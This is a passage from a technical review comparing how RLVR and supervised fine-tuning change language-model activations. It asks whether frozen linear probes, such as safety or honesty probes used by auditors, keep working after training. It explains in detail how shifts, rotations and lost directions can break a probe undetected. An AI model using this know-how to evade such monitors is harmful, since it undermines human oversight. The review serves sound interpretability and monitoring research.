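| The distilled 1.5B model | GRPO on code | 0.125 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT on mathematics and code | 17.946 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO on mathematics | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-4B | DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on mathematics | 0.052 |

If the values use natural logarithms, as is usual, a divergence of 0.05 means the approximation assigns the trained model's tokens about 95% of their true probability, as a geometric mean. At a divergence of 12.73, it assigns them about three millionths of their true probability.

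The two Qwen3-8B-Base models make the best comparison because they share a starting point, but their training data differed, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't match the learning rate or the amount of training. They also list 69.5% of the weights as unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter SFT model. This is probably a mistake, since Zhu and colleagues report that figure for the GRPO run that followed SFT.

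Activations can move a lot even when the linear approximation is good. The output of a single matrix, Wx, is exactly linear in W, so the approximation would be perfect however far the update moved the output. Direct measurements of activations are therefore more relevant to probes. Nguyen and colleagues collected activations from the starting and trained models and subtracted the mean from each set. They then measured the rotation of the directions of greatest variance and the spectrum drift, as Zhu and colleagues had done for weight matrices. Across the models, both were much smaller after RLVR than after SFT.

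Another test used the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similar the model's gradients are for each pair of inputs and stays constant in the lazy regime. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model tested on 256 examples, the kernel changed only slightly after reinforcement learning and much more after SFT.

This is good evidence that the published RLVR models kept the broad arrangement of their activations, but weaker evidence about probes. The measure of rotation covers only the strongest directions, and a concept may lie outside them. Subtracting the mean also removes any vector that training adds equally to every activation. Both measures would be zero for such a change, even if it pushed every example over a probe's threshold.

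The comparison also does not show that lazy training is unique to reinforcement learning or guaranteed by it. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which SFT was close to lazy, so the large departures from the lazy regime in their table may be specific to heavy SFT on long reasoning traces. RLVR can also leave the lazy regime. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model only on hard mathematics problems and extended the run from 512 to 2,048 steps, the linear approximation began to break down and accuracy on easier problems fell.

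They also ran an experiment linking lazy training to sparse updates. They pretrained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then trained it further with GRPO. The more uneven the pretraining data, the fewer weights GRPO changed and the longer the network took to learn the rare digits. Sparse updates may therefore be a sign of lazy training, which would make them indirect evidence that features are stable. However, a low learning rate combined with rounding can also produce sparse updates.

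### Imitating RLVR with added vectors

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, approached the question from the other side. They asked how much of RLVR's benefit they could reproduce without changing any weights. Their method had three steps:

1. They trained a model with GRPO or DAPO and used the result as a teacher.
2. They took the starting model, froze its weights, and added one trainable vector to the output of each layer from 5 to 20. Each vector was the same for every prompt and every token.
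3. They adjusted the vectors until the model's output probabilities came close to the teacher's. In some runs the text for this came from the model with the vectors, and in others from the teacher.

In Qwen3-4B the vectors contain 40,960 parameters, about 0.001% as many as the model. Across five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the vectors recovered over 85% of the gain from full reinforcement learning on most of the tasks, which covered mathematics, science, code and instruction following. The Qwen3 models ran with thinking mode off, while the distilled models wrote out their reasoning.

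The vectors did much worse at imitating teachers that had not been through reinforcement learning, and some of those runs collapsed. Cai and colleagues attribute this to how far the teacher's outputs were from the starting model's. Vectors did about as well as LoRA adapters or full training when the distance was small, but when it was large, full training did best and vectors did worst. If they are right, the effect of a light SFT run might also resemble that of an added vector, and the effect of a long enough reinforcement learning run might not.

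The 85% refers to benchmark results, and the share of the activation change that a constant vector can explain may be different. Cai and colleagues analyse this with a simplified model. Let Δ(x) be the correction that the starting model needs in context x to match the teacher, and let μ be its average over contexts. The best constant vector is μ, and it explains a share

ρ = ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + E‖Δ(x) − μ‖²)

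of the total, where E denotes the average over contexts and the lengths take account of how strongly each direction affects the output. For ρ to reach 0.85, the squared length of the average correction must be 5.7 times the variation around it. Cai and colleagues state that ρ isn't the same as the share of the benchmark gain, so their 85% doesn't establish this ratio.

### How consistent are the vectors, and where do they point?

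The vectors were broadly consistent when the starting model and the task stayed the same. At each layer, Cai and colleagues extracted a sequence of vectors, each at right angles to the ones before it. They compared these sequences across teachers trained in full and teachers trained with LoRA adapters of different ranks. Vectors at the same position in the sequence were more alike than vectors at different positions. Vectors learned from the model's own text also aligned with those learned from the teacher's text.

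The similarity between vectors varied across pairs of tasks. Among physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, skill transferred more between topics whose vectors were more similar. A linear fit explained 91% of the variation in transfer, but it was based on only six pairs of topics.

The vectors are consistent but not unique, since many different additions can produce similar improvements. On a science benchmark, the first set of vectors brought the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model to 67.5% accuracy. The eighth set, at right angles to the previous seven at every layer, still reached 62.0%. A vector that has a similar effect to RLVR therefore isn't necessarily the change that RLVR made inside the model, and Cai and colleagues also treat the vector and the change as separate quantities.

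The learned vectors mostly avoided the directions in which the activations vary most. They had 1% to 2% of their squared length in the top 10% of directions by activation variance, while a random vector would have about 10%. These top directions are the "principal subspace" here, whereas Zhu and colleagues used the term for the strongest directions of a weight matrix. When Cai and colleagues forced the vectors into the top 30% of directions, the vectors didn't recover the gain.

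They made a similar measurement on real activation changes, which bears more directly on probes. During reinforcement learning, they ran the current model and the starting model on the same text and took the difference between their activations. While training was stable, well under 10% of the squared difference lay in the principal subspace. In runs that later collapsed, this share rose before performance fell. Removing the principal component of the gradients during training kept the share low and prevented the collapse, while removing other components did not.

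This agrees with the small rotations that Nguyen and colleagues found. But Cai and colleagues point out that a low share doesn't indicate how large the whole change is. They also show that an update that avoids strong directions in the weights may still change the activations in strong directions, because the network's nonlinear functions can turn a change in weak directions into one in strong directions.

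### What an added vector would do to a probe

Suppose the whole effect of RLVR at one layer were to replace every activation h with h + δ. A frozen probe's score would become

w·h + b + w·δ

Every score would move by the same amount, w·δ. This pure shift, described earlier, leaves the AUROC unchanged but can make the threshold badly wrong.

An auditor could correct the threshold by running the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models and subtracting the average difference in score from b. A large spread in those differences would show that the change wasn't constant across texts.

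The size of the shift depends on the concept. In a space of 2,560 dimensions, the component of δ along a random direction is typically only about 2% of δ's length, but the component along a direction related to what the reward encourages could be much larger. Cai and colleagues checked which tokens their vectors promoted most directly. In the early and middle layers these tokens had no clear theme, but near the output they increasingly included "Wait", "But", "perhaps" and "Alternatively". Near the output, a probe for uncertainty or self-correction would probably move more than a probe for an unrelated concept.

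A constant vector fits the early and middle layers best. In Qwen3-4B, Cai and colleagues added a vector at one layer and measured the activations one layer later. When they added it in the early or middle layers, the main directions of variance hardly rotated and the mean moved only slightly. Near the output, both changed more, and a constant vector recovered less of the gain. Letting the vector's strength vary from token to token improved the results. In the layers near the output, the strength was mostly near zero or near its maximum, which suggests that the correction applies only to some tokens. If those tokens differ from the rest in the concept that a probe detects, the ranking of examples changes as well as the threshold.

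Neither Cai and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues tested a concept probe. One result described earlier doesn't fit the idea that training only adds a constant vector to the activations. After Ravulapalli and Chadha trained a model with GRPO on coding problems, refitting their probe recovered only about half of the accuracy that the frozen probe had lost. Adding a constant vector would have left the classes exactly as separable as before, so refitting should have recovered all of it.

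## How far do the activations move under each method, and why?

In three comparisons of models trained by both methods, activations moved less during reinforcement learning than during SFT. Two of the three used a learning rate fifty times higher for SFT, which could explain some or all of the difference. The third used similar learning rates and still found a large gap. The best-supported explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, which keeps its output probabilities close to where they started. However, the supporting experiments mostly measured the loss of old skills, and activations can move without that loss.

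### One set of problems, two training methods

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems in three ways. They trained one model with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers, and two with SFT on correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B. One SFT model was trained on solutions written in Qwen3-32B's thinking mode, which produces a long chain of thought, and the other on solutions written with that mode off.

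To measure how far the activations moved, Huan and colleagues ran benchmark questions through the models and used principal component analysis to find two main directions of variation at each layer. They took the mean activation along these directions, averaged it over the layers, and calculated the distance between the starting model's result and the trained model's.

| Training of Qwen3-14B-Base | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks |
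|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |
| SFT on thinking-mode solutions | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| SFT on non-thinking solutions | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |

On mathematics, GRPO moved the activations less than half as far as either SFT run. On non-reasoning tasks, such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage, it moved them about as far as SFT on thinking-mode solutions did. Yet the GRPO model averaged 53.2% on these tasks and the SFT model 21.1%, compared with 45.7% for the starting model. Similar shifts in the mean activation can therefore accompany very different changes in behaviour.

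Because this measure tracks the mean, it can detect the kind of shift that makes a probe's threshold inaccurate. But it covers only two directions per layer, so a concept direction at right angles to both could move without affecting the measure.

Huan and colleagues also measured published models. General-Reasoner, trained with reinforcement learning from Qwen3-14B-Base, moved by 2.9 on mathematics and 64.8 on non-reasoning tasks. A version they trained with SFT on the same question set moved by 7.9 and 118.2. Among the other SFT models, the non-reasoning shift was 5,486 for OpenThinker2-7B but only 7.5 for S1.1-32B. On mathematics, S1.1-32B moved slightly less than DAPO-Qwen-32B, a reinforcement learning model of the same size (2.4 compared with 2.6). These models differ in starting points and data, but they show that SFT doesn't always move the activations far.

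The outputs also changed less under reinforcement learning. On a mathematics benchmark, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.084 for the GRPO model and 0.372 for the SFT model trained on non-thinking solutions. On an instruction-following benchmark, the figures were 0.019 and 0.283. Huan and colleagues also had each trained model write answers and checked how highly the starting model ranked each token. The average change in rank was 0.98 for the GRPO model and 10.6 for the same SFT model.

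One example was a request for a resignation email. In the GRPO model's answer, 14 tokens had changed rank, while an SFT model's answer had 158, including many instances of "Wait" and "Hmm". Some of that difference comes from length, because a model that reasons before writing an email produces more tokens. When a probe is run on the model's own answers, both the text and the activations for a given text have changed.

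### Comparing the arrangement of many texts

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared whole activation spaces. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on new tasks, then chose a GRPO model and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task. Matching accuracy matters because a model that has learned more would probably change more. They fed both models random Wikipedia paragraphs, which were unrelated to the training.

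Their measure is a variant of centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same texts. It has four steps:

1. Run n texts through both models, and subtract the mean activation in each.
2. In each model, take the dot product of the activations for every pair of texts. This gives two n × n tables of similarities.
3. Keep only the pairs of texts that are among each other's k nearest neighbours in both models.
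4. Treat the remaining entries of each table as a long vector, and compute the cosine between the two vectors.

Ordinary CKA skips the third step and uses all pairs. The nearest-neighbour version, CKNNA, focuses on local structure. Suppose only two pairs of neighbours remain, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 in the starting model. The score is 1 if training leaves these similarities unchanged and 0.6 if training swaps them.

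The GRPO model had a CKNNA score of 0.94 against the starting model, and the SFT model had a score of 0.56. This agrees with the small rotations Nguyen and colleagues measured in activations after RLVR. It is also stronger evidence than the two-direction measure, because CKNNA uses every dimension of the activations and the two models had learned the task about equally well. The scores aren't percentages preserved, so 0.56 doesn't mean that 44% of the concept directions were lost.

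### Shared features and new ones

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) broke the activations down into individual features to identify what had changed, which a similarity score can't do. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 problems that Huan and colleagues had used. As in that study, the SFT models copied solutions by Qwen3-32B and the GRPO models received only a reward for the final answer, so the "identical" data had only the problems in common.

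Their tool was a sparse crosscoder, which extends the sparse autoencoder, a learned dictionary that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few feature directions. A crosscoder takes activations from two models for the same token and describes both with one list of feature strengths. Each feature has a separate direction vector in each model. If a feature matters in only one model, its vector in the other shrinks towards zero. Shi and colleagues scored each feature by

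(length of its vector in the trained model) / (sum of its lengths in both models)

A feature with a length of 4 in the trained model and 1 in the starting model scores 0.8. A score of 0.5 means the feature is equally strong in both models, a score near 1 means it is new, and a score near 0 means training removed it.

At the middle layer, most features scored about 0.5 after either kind of training. After SFT, many scored above 0.8, and some of the starting model's features had nearly disappeared. After GRPO, few features were close to either extreme. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and again when they fitted one crosscoder to the starting, SFT and GRPO models together, which avoids having to match features between separately trained dictionaries.

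The main weakness of this score for probes is that it compares only the lengths of the two vectors. A feature whose vector has turned by 90° but kept its length still scores 0.5 and counts as shared. The results are good evidence that SFT adds and removes more features, but they don't show that the shared features point in the same direction as before.

Shi and colleagues also followed the features through training, using a new crosscoder for every fifth of an epoch. At each point, they listed the 50 features most specific to the trained model. The lists overlapped heavily from early in SFT, but had almost nothing in common until late in GRPO. They interpreted this as continual reorganisation under reinforcement learning. However, so few features may have been specific to the GRPO model that small differences between the crosscoders determined the top 50.

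In a last experiment, Shi and colleagues tested whether the starting model already had the features that GRPO relied on. They collected questions outside mathematics that the starting model got wrong and the GRPO model got right. On all five benchmarks, 50 features in the 4-billion-parameter model and 16 in the 7-billion-parameter model were more active after GRPO. Setting these features to a high value in the starting model corrected 12.5% to 55.6% of its wrong answers, depending on the model and benchmark.

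This would fit the idea that reinforcement learning amplifies existing features. But Shi and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen features. The starting model had failed all of these questions, so any change to its multiple-choice answers could only raise the score.

### Why training on the model's own answers could keep it close

Many different sets of output probabilities can solve the same task. *RL's Razor* argues that reinforcement learning tends to find the solution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, while SFT moves the model toward the distribution of the example answers, even if that is far from where it started.

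Suppose a question has four possible answers, of which A and B are correct, and the model gives A four times as often as B. If reinforcement learning discards the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their old proportions, A remains four times as likely as B. SFT on a dataset in which every answer is B would have to move all the probability to B, which the model rarely gave.

| Answer | Starting probability | Wrong answers discarded | SFT on B only |
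|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B (correct) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| C (wrong) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| D (wrong) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence from the start | 0 | 0.69 | 2.30 |

Both solutions are always correct, but the second is much further from the starting model. No always-correct solution in this example can have a divergence below 0.69. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training, the family that includes GRPO, converges to the closest solution the model can represent. They treat this result as an explanation of a tendency, not a guarantee, because the proof assumes a class of models with a simple geometric structure, which neural networks don't generally have.

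They tested the idea on a small network, pretrained to classify pictures of clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit is even or odd. For the digit task, the network names a digit, and any digit of the right parity counts as correct. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. This setup let them run about 500 trials per method, and choose the SFT labels freely:

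- With arbitrary labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit, SFT forgot more than GRPO at the same accuracy on the new task.
- With "oracle" labels, calculated to be correct while staying as close as possible to the network's original probabilities, SFT forgot less than GRPO.
- With labels produced by a network that had already been through reinforcement learning, SFT matched the trade-off of reinforcement learning.

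The KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across all the methods, and for 71% in the language models. SFT can therefore cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning, or less, if its target answers are close to what the model would already have produced.

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in another respect, because it also learns from wrong answers. Lai and colleagues (2025) proposed this as the reason why it forgets less. To separate the two explanations, Shenfeld and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions with four methods:

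| Method | Source of the answers | Learns from wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model itself | Yes |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model itself | No |
| SimPO, a preference method | Other models | Yes |
| SFT | Another model | No |

1–0 Reinforce is effectively SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new answers sampled throughout training. It behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO behaved much like SFT. The source of the answers mattered, but learning from wrong answers made little difference.

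These experiments explain forgetting better than they explain the movement of activations. In the small network, the size of the activation change accounted for only 52% to 55% of the variation in forgetting, and its relationship with forgetting differed between training methods. Shenfeld and colleagues report CKNNA scores only for the ordinary GRPO and SFT models. They didn't check whether SFT on low-divergence answers would also raise the score from 0.56 to about 0.94, though it is reasonable to predict that it would.

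### Learning rate and the number of updates

Different learning rates could be a simpler explanation in the two studies that used the 47,000 mathematics problems. Huan and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for GRPO and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT. With the Adam optimiser, each SFT update could therefore move a weight about fifty times as far as a GRPO update.

GRPO made more updates than SFT, but not enough to make up for its lower learning rate. In the 14-billion-parameter runs, GRPO took 140 steps, each with 512 problems divided into batches of 128, for about 560 updates. SFT went through its examples one and a half times in batches of 512, for about 138 updates. If every update moved a weight in the same direction, the weight would move about 0.00056 under GRPO and 0.0069 under SFT, which is 12 times as far. If the updates had random signs, the weight would move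 about 25 times as far under SFT as under GRPO. The same calculation for Shi and colleagues' runs gives a factor of 25 to 35.

A difference this large could explain much of what these two studies found, including the larger number of new features after SFT. It could also explain some of the damage to other skills. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, SFT on mathematics cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on commonsense questions from 77.6% to 30.1%, while GRPO left it at 76.1%.

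The learning rate is a much less likely explanation for the result in *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld and colleagues tried rates from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for GRPO and from 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT. Their lowest GRPO rate was ten times the rate used for GRPO in the other two studies. By their published settings, GRPO also made at least as many updates as SFT, because it used eight problems per round, while SFT used 16 to 128 examples per batch and made at most two passes through the data.

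Learning rates from the two ranges could still differ by up to a factor of nine, and Shenfeld and colleagues don't give the rates for the two models whose activations they compared. Equal learning rates also don't guarantee equal movement, because successive steps cancel more when the training signal is noisy. But step size alone probably doesn't explain a gap as wide as 0.94 to 0.56.

### Unfamiliar text and gentler SFT

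Another explanation, proposed earlier for dense weight updates, is that a model has to change more to learn text it would rarely have written. This is close to the argument in *RL's Razor*, because training on a model's own answers is one way to avoid unfamiliar text.

Huan and colleagues trained two SFT models from the same starting model, with the same problems, teacher and learning rate. The only difference was whether the teacher wrote its solutions in thinking mode. On non-reasoning tasks, the activations shifted by 38.2 after SFT on the thinking-mode solutions and by 113.7 after SFT on the others. They shifted by 36.9 after GRPO, so the choice of text made a much larger difference than the switch from thinking-mode SFT to GRPO. Huan and colleagues didn't measure how likely the starting model had been to write either set of solutions, so their result doesn't show that unfamiliarity caused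 the effect of the text.

SFT can also become gentler through a change in the loss. One option is a KL penalty, as in the runs by Elcock and colleagues. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead restricts changes to the principal subspace of each weight matrix. It adds to the SFT loss the penalty

λ‖UᵀΔW V‖²

where ΔW is the change in the matrix, and U and V contain its 768 strongest output and input directions. The penalty is the sum of the squared changes in how the matrix connects its strongest inputs to its strongest outputs. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this block makes up only 3.5% of the possible changes, and the other 96.5% remain unrestricted. The name is slightly misleading, because the penalty also limits changes in the strength of these channels.

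The paper tested the method on three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on mathematical reasoning. The penalty reduced the rotation of the principal subspaces and kept the mean activations closer to those of the starting model than ordinary SFT did. This is useful evidence because both conditions used SFT and differed only in the penalty, whereas the comparisons between reinforcement learning and SFT changed many things at once.

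The benefits to other skills were smaller. Ordinary SFT lowered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 1.42 percentage points, and the penalty reduced that drop to 0.67. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the drop from 6.20 points to 4.56. The Llama model's average rose after SFT with or without the penalty. Average mathematics scores were slightly higher with the penalty in all three models, so it didn't make them learn less.

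In the same experiments, a method called Dynamic Fine-Tuning moved the mean activations further than ordinary SFT, at least in the two directions that the paper plots. This method multiplies the training signal for each token by the probability that the model gives that token, so unlikely tokens count for less. The result doesn't fit the idea that unfamiliar tokens are the main reason why activations move, because the method should then have kept them close to their starting point.

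Dynamic Fine-Tuning nevertheless preserved the two Qwen models' other skills slightly better than the rotation penalty did, partly because it taught them less mathematics. Activations moved furthest in a model that had forgotten relatively little. *RL's Razor* also reports a weak link between activation change and forgetting, so benchmark scores can't replace a test of the activations themselves.

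### Attention heads after SFT and after further reinforcement learning

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, studied which attention heads in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct affect its answers to chemistry questions. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For pairs of questions that differed in one respect, such as the molecule, they replaced some heads' outputs on one question with their outputs on the other. They then searched separately in each model for a small set of heads, which they call the circuit, whose replacement changed the answer accordingly.

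The starting model's circuit had 297 heads, or 51.6% of the total. After SFT on science questions, the circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of the original heads. After reinforcement learning instead, the circuit had about 296 heads and included 68% of the original heads.

Circuits this large overlap a good deal by chance. A random selection of 46% of all heads, the size of the SFT circuit, would include about 46% of the original circuit, so the SFT result is only about 6 points above chance. The reinforcement learning result is about 17 points above chance. Judging how much of the remaining difference is real change requires knowing how closely two searches on the same model would agree.

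Rojas Nunez and colleagues first trained the SFT model, then continued training it with a variant of GRPO to produce the reinforcement learning model. The comparison is therefore between SFT alone and SFT followed by reinforcement learning. If the measurements are right, reinforcement learning brought back some of the heads that SFT had displaced, but this doesn't show that it would have left them in place if applied directly to the starting model. The paper plots both methods as starting with the original circuit intact, which is hard to reconcile with this order of training.

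The model with the better-preserved circuit had the larger KL divergence from the starting model. Rojas Nunez and colleagues take this as a sign that output probabilities don't reliably reflect internal change. The result weakens any inference from a small change in output to a small change inside the model. It doesn't directly contradict *RL's Razor*, because they measured divergence on tests of older skills, while Shenfeld and colleagues found a relationship involving divergence on the new task. The evidence comes from a single model and covers only attention heads, so it doesn't show whether directions in the residual stream moved.

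### What a similarity score can miss

A high CKA score is compatible with the complete failure of a frozen probe. Let X be a table of activations with one row for each text. If training rotates the whole activation space, the new table is XQ, where Q is a rotation matrix. The table of similarities becomes

(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

which is the same as before, because QQᵀ is the identity matrix. CKA therefore equals exactly 1. So does CKNNA, because a rotation also leaves every text's nearest neighbours unchanged.

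Suppose a probe reads the first coordinate, and the rotation swaps the first and second coordinates. If the second coordinate was unrelated to the concept, the frozen probe's AUROC falls to 0.5, but a refitted probe works as well as the original did before the rotation. CKA would also still be 1 in the earlier example of a rotation to a cosine of 0.72, if the whole space had rotated together.

Further training is unlikely to rotate the whole space so neatly, because every later layer would have to adjust. Losing a single direction is a more realistic danger, and an average over all directions can easily hide it. Suppose the activations vary equally and independently along 101 directions, one of which carries the concept. If training erases that direction and leaves the other 100 unchanged, ordinary CKA is √(100/101), or about 0.995. Both the frozen and the refitted probe would perform at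 chance, even though this score is higher than the 0.94 that Shenfeld and colleagues found after reinforcement learning.

Like the activation measures that Nguyen and colleagues used, CKA subtracts the mean, so it can't detect a shift that is the same for every text.

A low score doesn't prove failure either, because the texts' activations may have moved relative to one another in directions the probe doesn't measure.

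## Do frozen probes read a model better after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning?

In the most direct comparison published so far, a frozen probe transferred better after RLVR than after SFT. But that comparison included only one SFT model, the SFT and RLVR runs started from different models, and the probe classified news articles by topic. A better-matched study of four models found that SFT weakened the separation of several safety-related concepts while GRPO largely preserved it, but that study didn't apply a frozen probe. Frozen probes therefore plausibly work better after reinforcement learning, but how much better a safety probe would work is unknown.

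### A news-topic probe on two pairs of models

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, asked whether models trained to reason make better embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for search and comparison. To explain their results, they compared activations before and after training in several ways, including a frozen-probe test. They fitted a linear probe on the starting model's activations for AG News, a collection of news articles in four topics, and applied it unchanged to the trained model's activations.

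The main comparison used two pairs of models. The SFT pair was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning it on R1's reasoning traces. The RLVR pair was that distilled model and Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, which came from ProRL, an unusually long run of GRPO.

The probe transferred better in the RLVR pair. Chan and colleagues present the accuracies in bar charts without a table of values, and their text says only which pair did better. Their summary describes the linear readout as "degraded" after SFT and "transferred" after RLVR. These results are enough to rank the two pairs, but not to estimate how much accuracy an auditor would lose.

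The test also can't distinguish between kinds of failure. Chan and colleagues compared the frozen probe's accuracy on the trained model with its accuracy on the starting model, but not with the accuracy of a probe refitted on the trained model. A drop could mean that topics had become harder to decode, that their directions had turned, or only that the activations had shifted. A four-topic probe is sensitive to shifts because it computes one score per topic and picks the highest. If training adds a vector δ to every activation, the score for topic k changes by wₖ·δ, which differs from topic to topic. The probe may then choose one topic far too often, even though the articles are as separable as before.

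Leask and Al Moubayed found that simple transformations of this kind partly explain some cases where probes transfer poorly from a base model to its fine-tuned version. They rewrote probe directions as weighted sums of as few as ten activations, without losing accuracy on the task. In principle, an auditor could run the texts that produced those activations through the trained model and rebuild the direction with the same weights, without new labels. If training had rotated the whole space by Q, the rebuilt direction would be Qw, and (Qw)·(Qh) = w·h, so every score would stay the same.

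### Neighbours before and after training

Chan and colleagues also measured linear CKA, which fell under SFT and stayed high under RLVR. For finer detail, they compared each token's nearest neighbours in the two models of a pair. They ran both models on the same text and, in each model, listed the k tokens whose activations were most similar to a given token's. They then divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one list.

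| Pair | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT: Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and its distilled version | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.132 |
| RLVR: the distilled model and its ProRL version | 0.455 | 0.484 | 0.577 |

These fractions are lower than the share of neighbours kept. If two lists of ten neighbours have six in common, they contain fourteen distinct neighbours, so the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. An overlap of 0.484 means that a typical token kept about six and a half of its ten nearest neighbours, and 0.068 means about one.

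The RLVR pair's neighbourhoods were much more stable, but about a third of the neighbours had changed. Such changes matter little for a news-topic probe, because two articles on sport can swap places without crossing the boundary to business. They could matter more for a concept that separates otherwise nearly identical texts, such as honest and dishonest answers to the same question.

### Is the map between the two models "nearly a permutation"?

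A probe depends on particular coordinates, so Chan and colleagues also tested whether training had mixed them. They found the rotation O that best maps the starting model's activations X onto the trained model's activations Y, by minimising ‖XO − Y‖². If each coordinate in one model corresponds to a single coordinate in the other, every row of O has one entry of magnitude 1 and zeros elsewhere. If training has mixed the coordinates, each row has many nonzero entries.

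Their score measures this spread. The squares of the entries in a row sum to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. The score is

1 − (average entropy of the rows) / log D

where D is the number of coordinates. It is 1 for a permutation, which only reorders coordinates, and 0 if every row is spread evenly over all of them. A score of s corresponds to an even spread over about D^(1 − s) coordinates.

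Chan and colleagues write that prolonged RLVR gives a map that is "nearly a permutation matrix", but the table beside this claim gives that pair a score of 0.161, only slightly above the SFT pair's 0.108. With 1,536 coordinates, 0.161 corresponds to a spread over about 470 of them. A random rotation would score about 0.10. A score of 0.863 in the same table would fit the description, but it belongs to the two embedding models they built from this pair by further training. The claim also conflicts with their abstract, where they report that RLVR makes the coordinates drift.

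The appendix has scores for six more pairs trained with reinforcement learning and for a second set of texts. The first set contains long solutions to hard mathematics problems, and the second is MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of questions from many subjects. The column on mixing shows the mathematics scores after the conversion above.

| Starting model | Further training | Score, mathematics solutions | Coordinates mixed | Score, MMLU-Pro |
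|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | SFT on R1's traces | 0.108 | about 700 | 0.223 |
| Distilled 1.5B | ProRL | 0.161 | about 470 | 0.834 |
| Qwen3-4B | DAPO, mathematics | 0.437 | about 83 | 0.971 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PPO, chat | 0.634 | about 20 | 0.992 |
| Distilled 7B | DAPO, mathematics | 0.658 | about 17 | 0.962 |
| Qwen3-4B | PSR, mathematics | 0.812 | about 4 | 0.984 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO, mathematics | 0.948 | 1 to 2 | 0.996 |
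| Qwen2.5-0.5B | GRPO, mathematics | 0.992 | 1 | 0.998 |

On general questions, "near-permutation" fairly describes six of the seven reinforcement learning pairs and almost fits the seventh, ProRL. On mathematical reasoning, it fits two or three. A probe that works on news articles could therefore fail on the same model's chains of thought, and the frozen-probe test covered only news.

However, the low scores on mathematics could come partly or entirely from text too uniform to determine the rotation, rather than from a real change in how the models process reasoning. The main analysis used only 32 solutions, all written by Qwen3-32B. Activations from such similar texts vary little in many directions, and the best rotation in those directions depends mostly on noise, but the score counts every coordinate equally.

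A high score doesn't guarantee that a frozen probe will work either, because a map that swaps two coordinates still scores 1. So Chan and colleagues also correlated each coordinate with the same coordinate in the other model. The correlations were weak after SFT and much stronger after RLVR, where they dropped clearly only after the prolonged run. Apart from the probe itself, this is their most relevant measure, because a frozen probe applies each weight to the same coordinate as before.

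### Embedding benchmarks

Chan and colleagues compared the models as embedding models by training both members of each pair on the same 1.6 million examples. This training moved the embeddings of matching texts closer together and those of other texts further apart. They tested the resulting models on a multilingual benchmark, a code benchmark and BRIGHT, which tests searches that require reasoning. Each figure is the trained model's score minus the starting model's, averaged over three random seeds.

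| Starting model and further training | Multilingual | Code | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base, SFT | −12.03 | +0.99 | +0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GRPO | +0.02 | +0.12 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | −0.19 | −0.26 | +0.18 |
| Distilled 1.5B, ProRL | +0.06 | +0.40 | +0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B, PSR | −0.06 | +0.67 | +0.07 |

RLVR made almost no difference. The contrast with SFT depends on one small model, whose score fell sharply on one benchmark. That model isn't the SFT model from the probe test, and it improved slightly on the other two benchmarks, as several of the RLVR models did.

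These results are weak evidence about frozen probes, because embedding training updated all the weights for 782 steps. The benchmarks therefore measure what a model can do after substantial retraining, which is closer to testing a refitted probe than a frozen one. In a blog post about the study, *The surprising truth about embeddings trained with RLVR*, Chan nevertheless assures developers that they can have the benefits of RLVR without fear of degrading the model's semantic understanding. Given the ProRL model's score of 0.161 on mathematical reasoning, that assurance is too strong for anyone who relies on fixed directions.

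### Why the two pairs don't isolate the training method

The SFT run turned a base model for mathematics into one that writes long chains of thought. The RLVR run started from a model that could already do this and improved it. Because the SFT run taught a new way of writing, it would probably have changed activations more even if the choice of method made no difference. The runs also differed in their data and length. The same problem affects several of the weight comparisons described earlier, which used the same distilled model.

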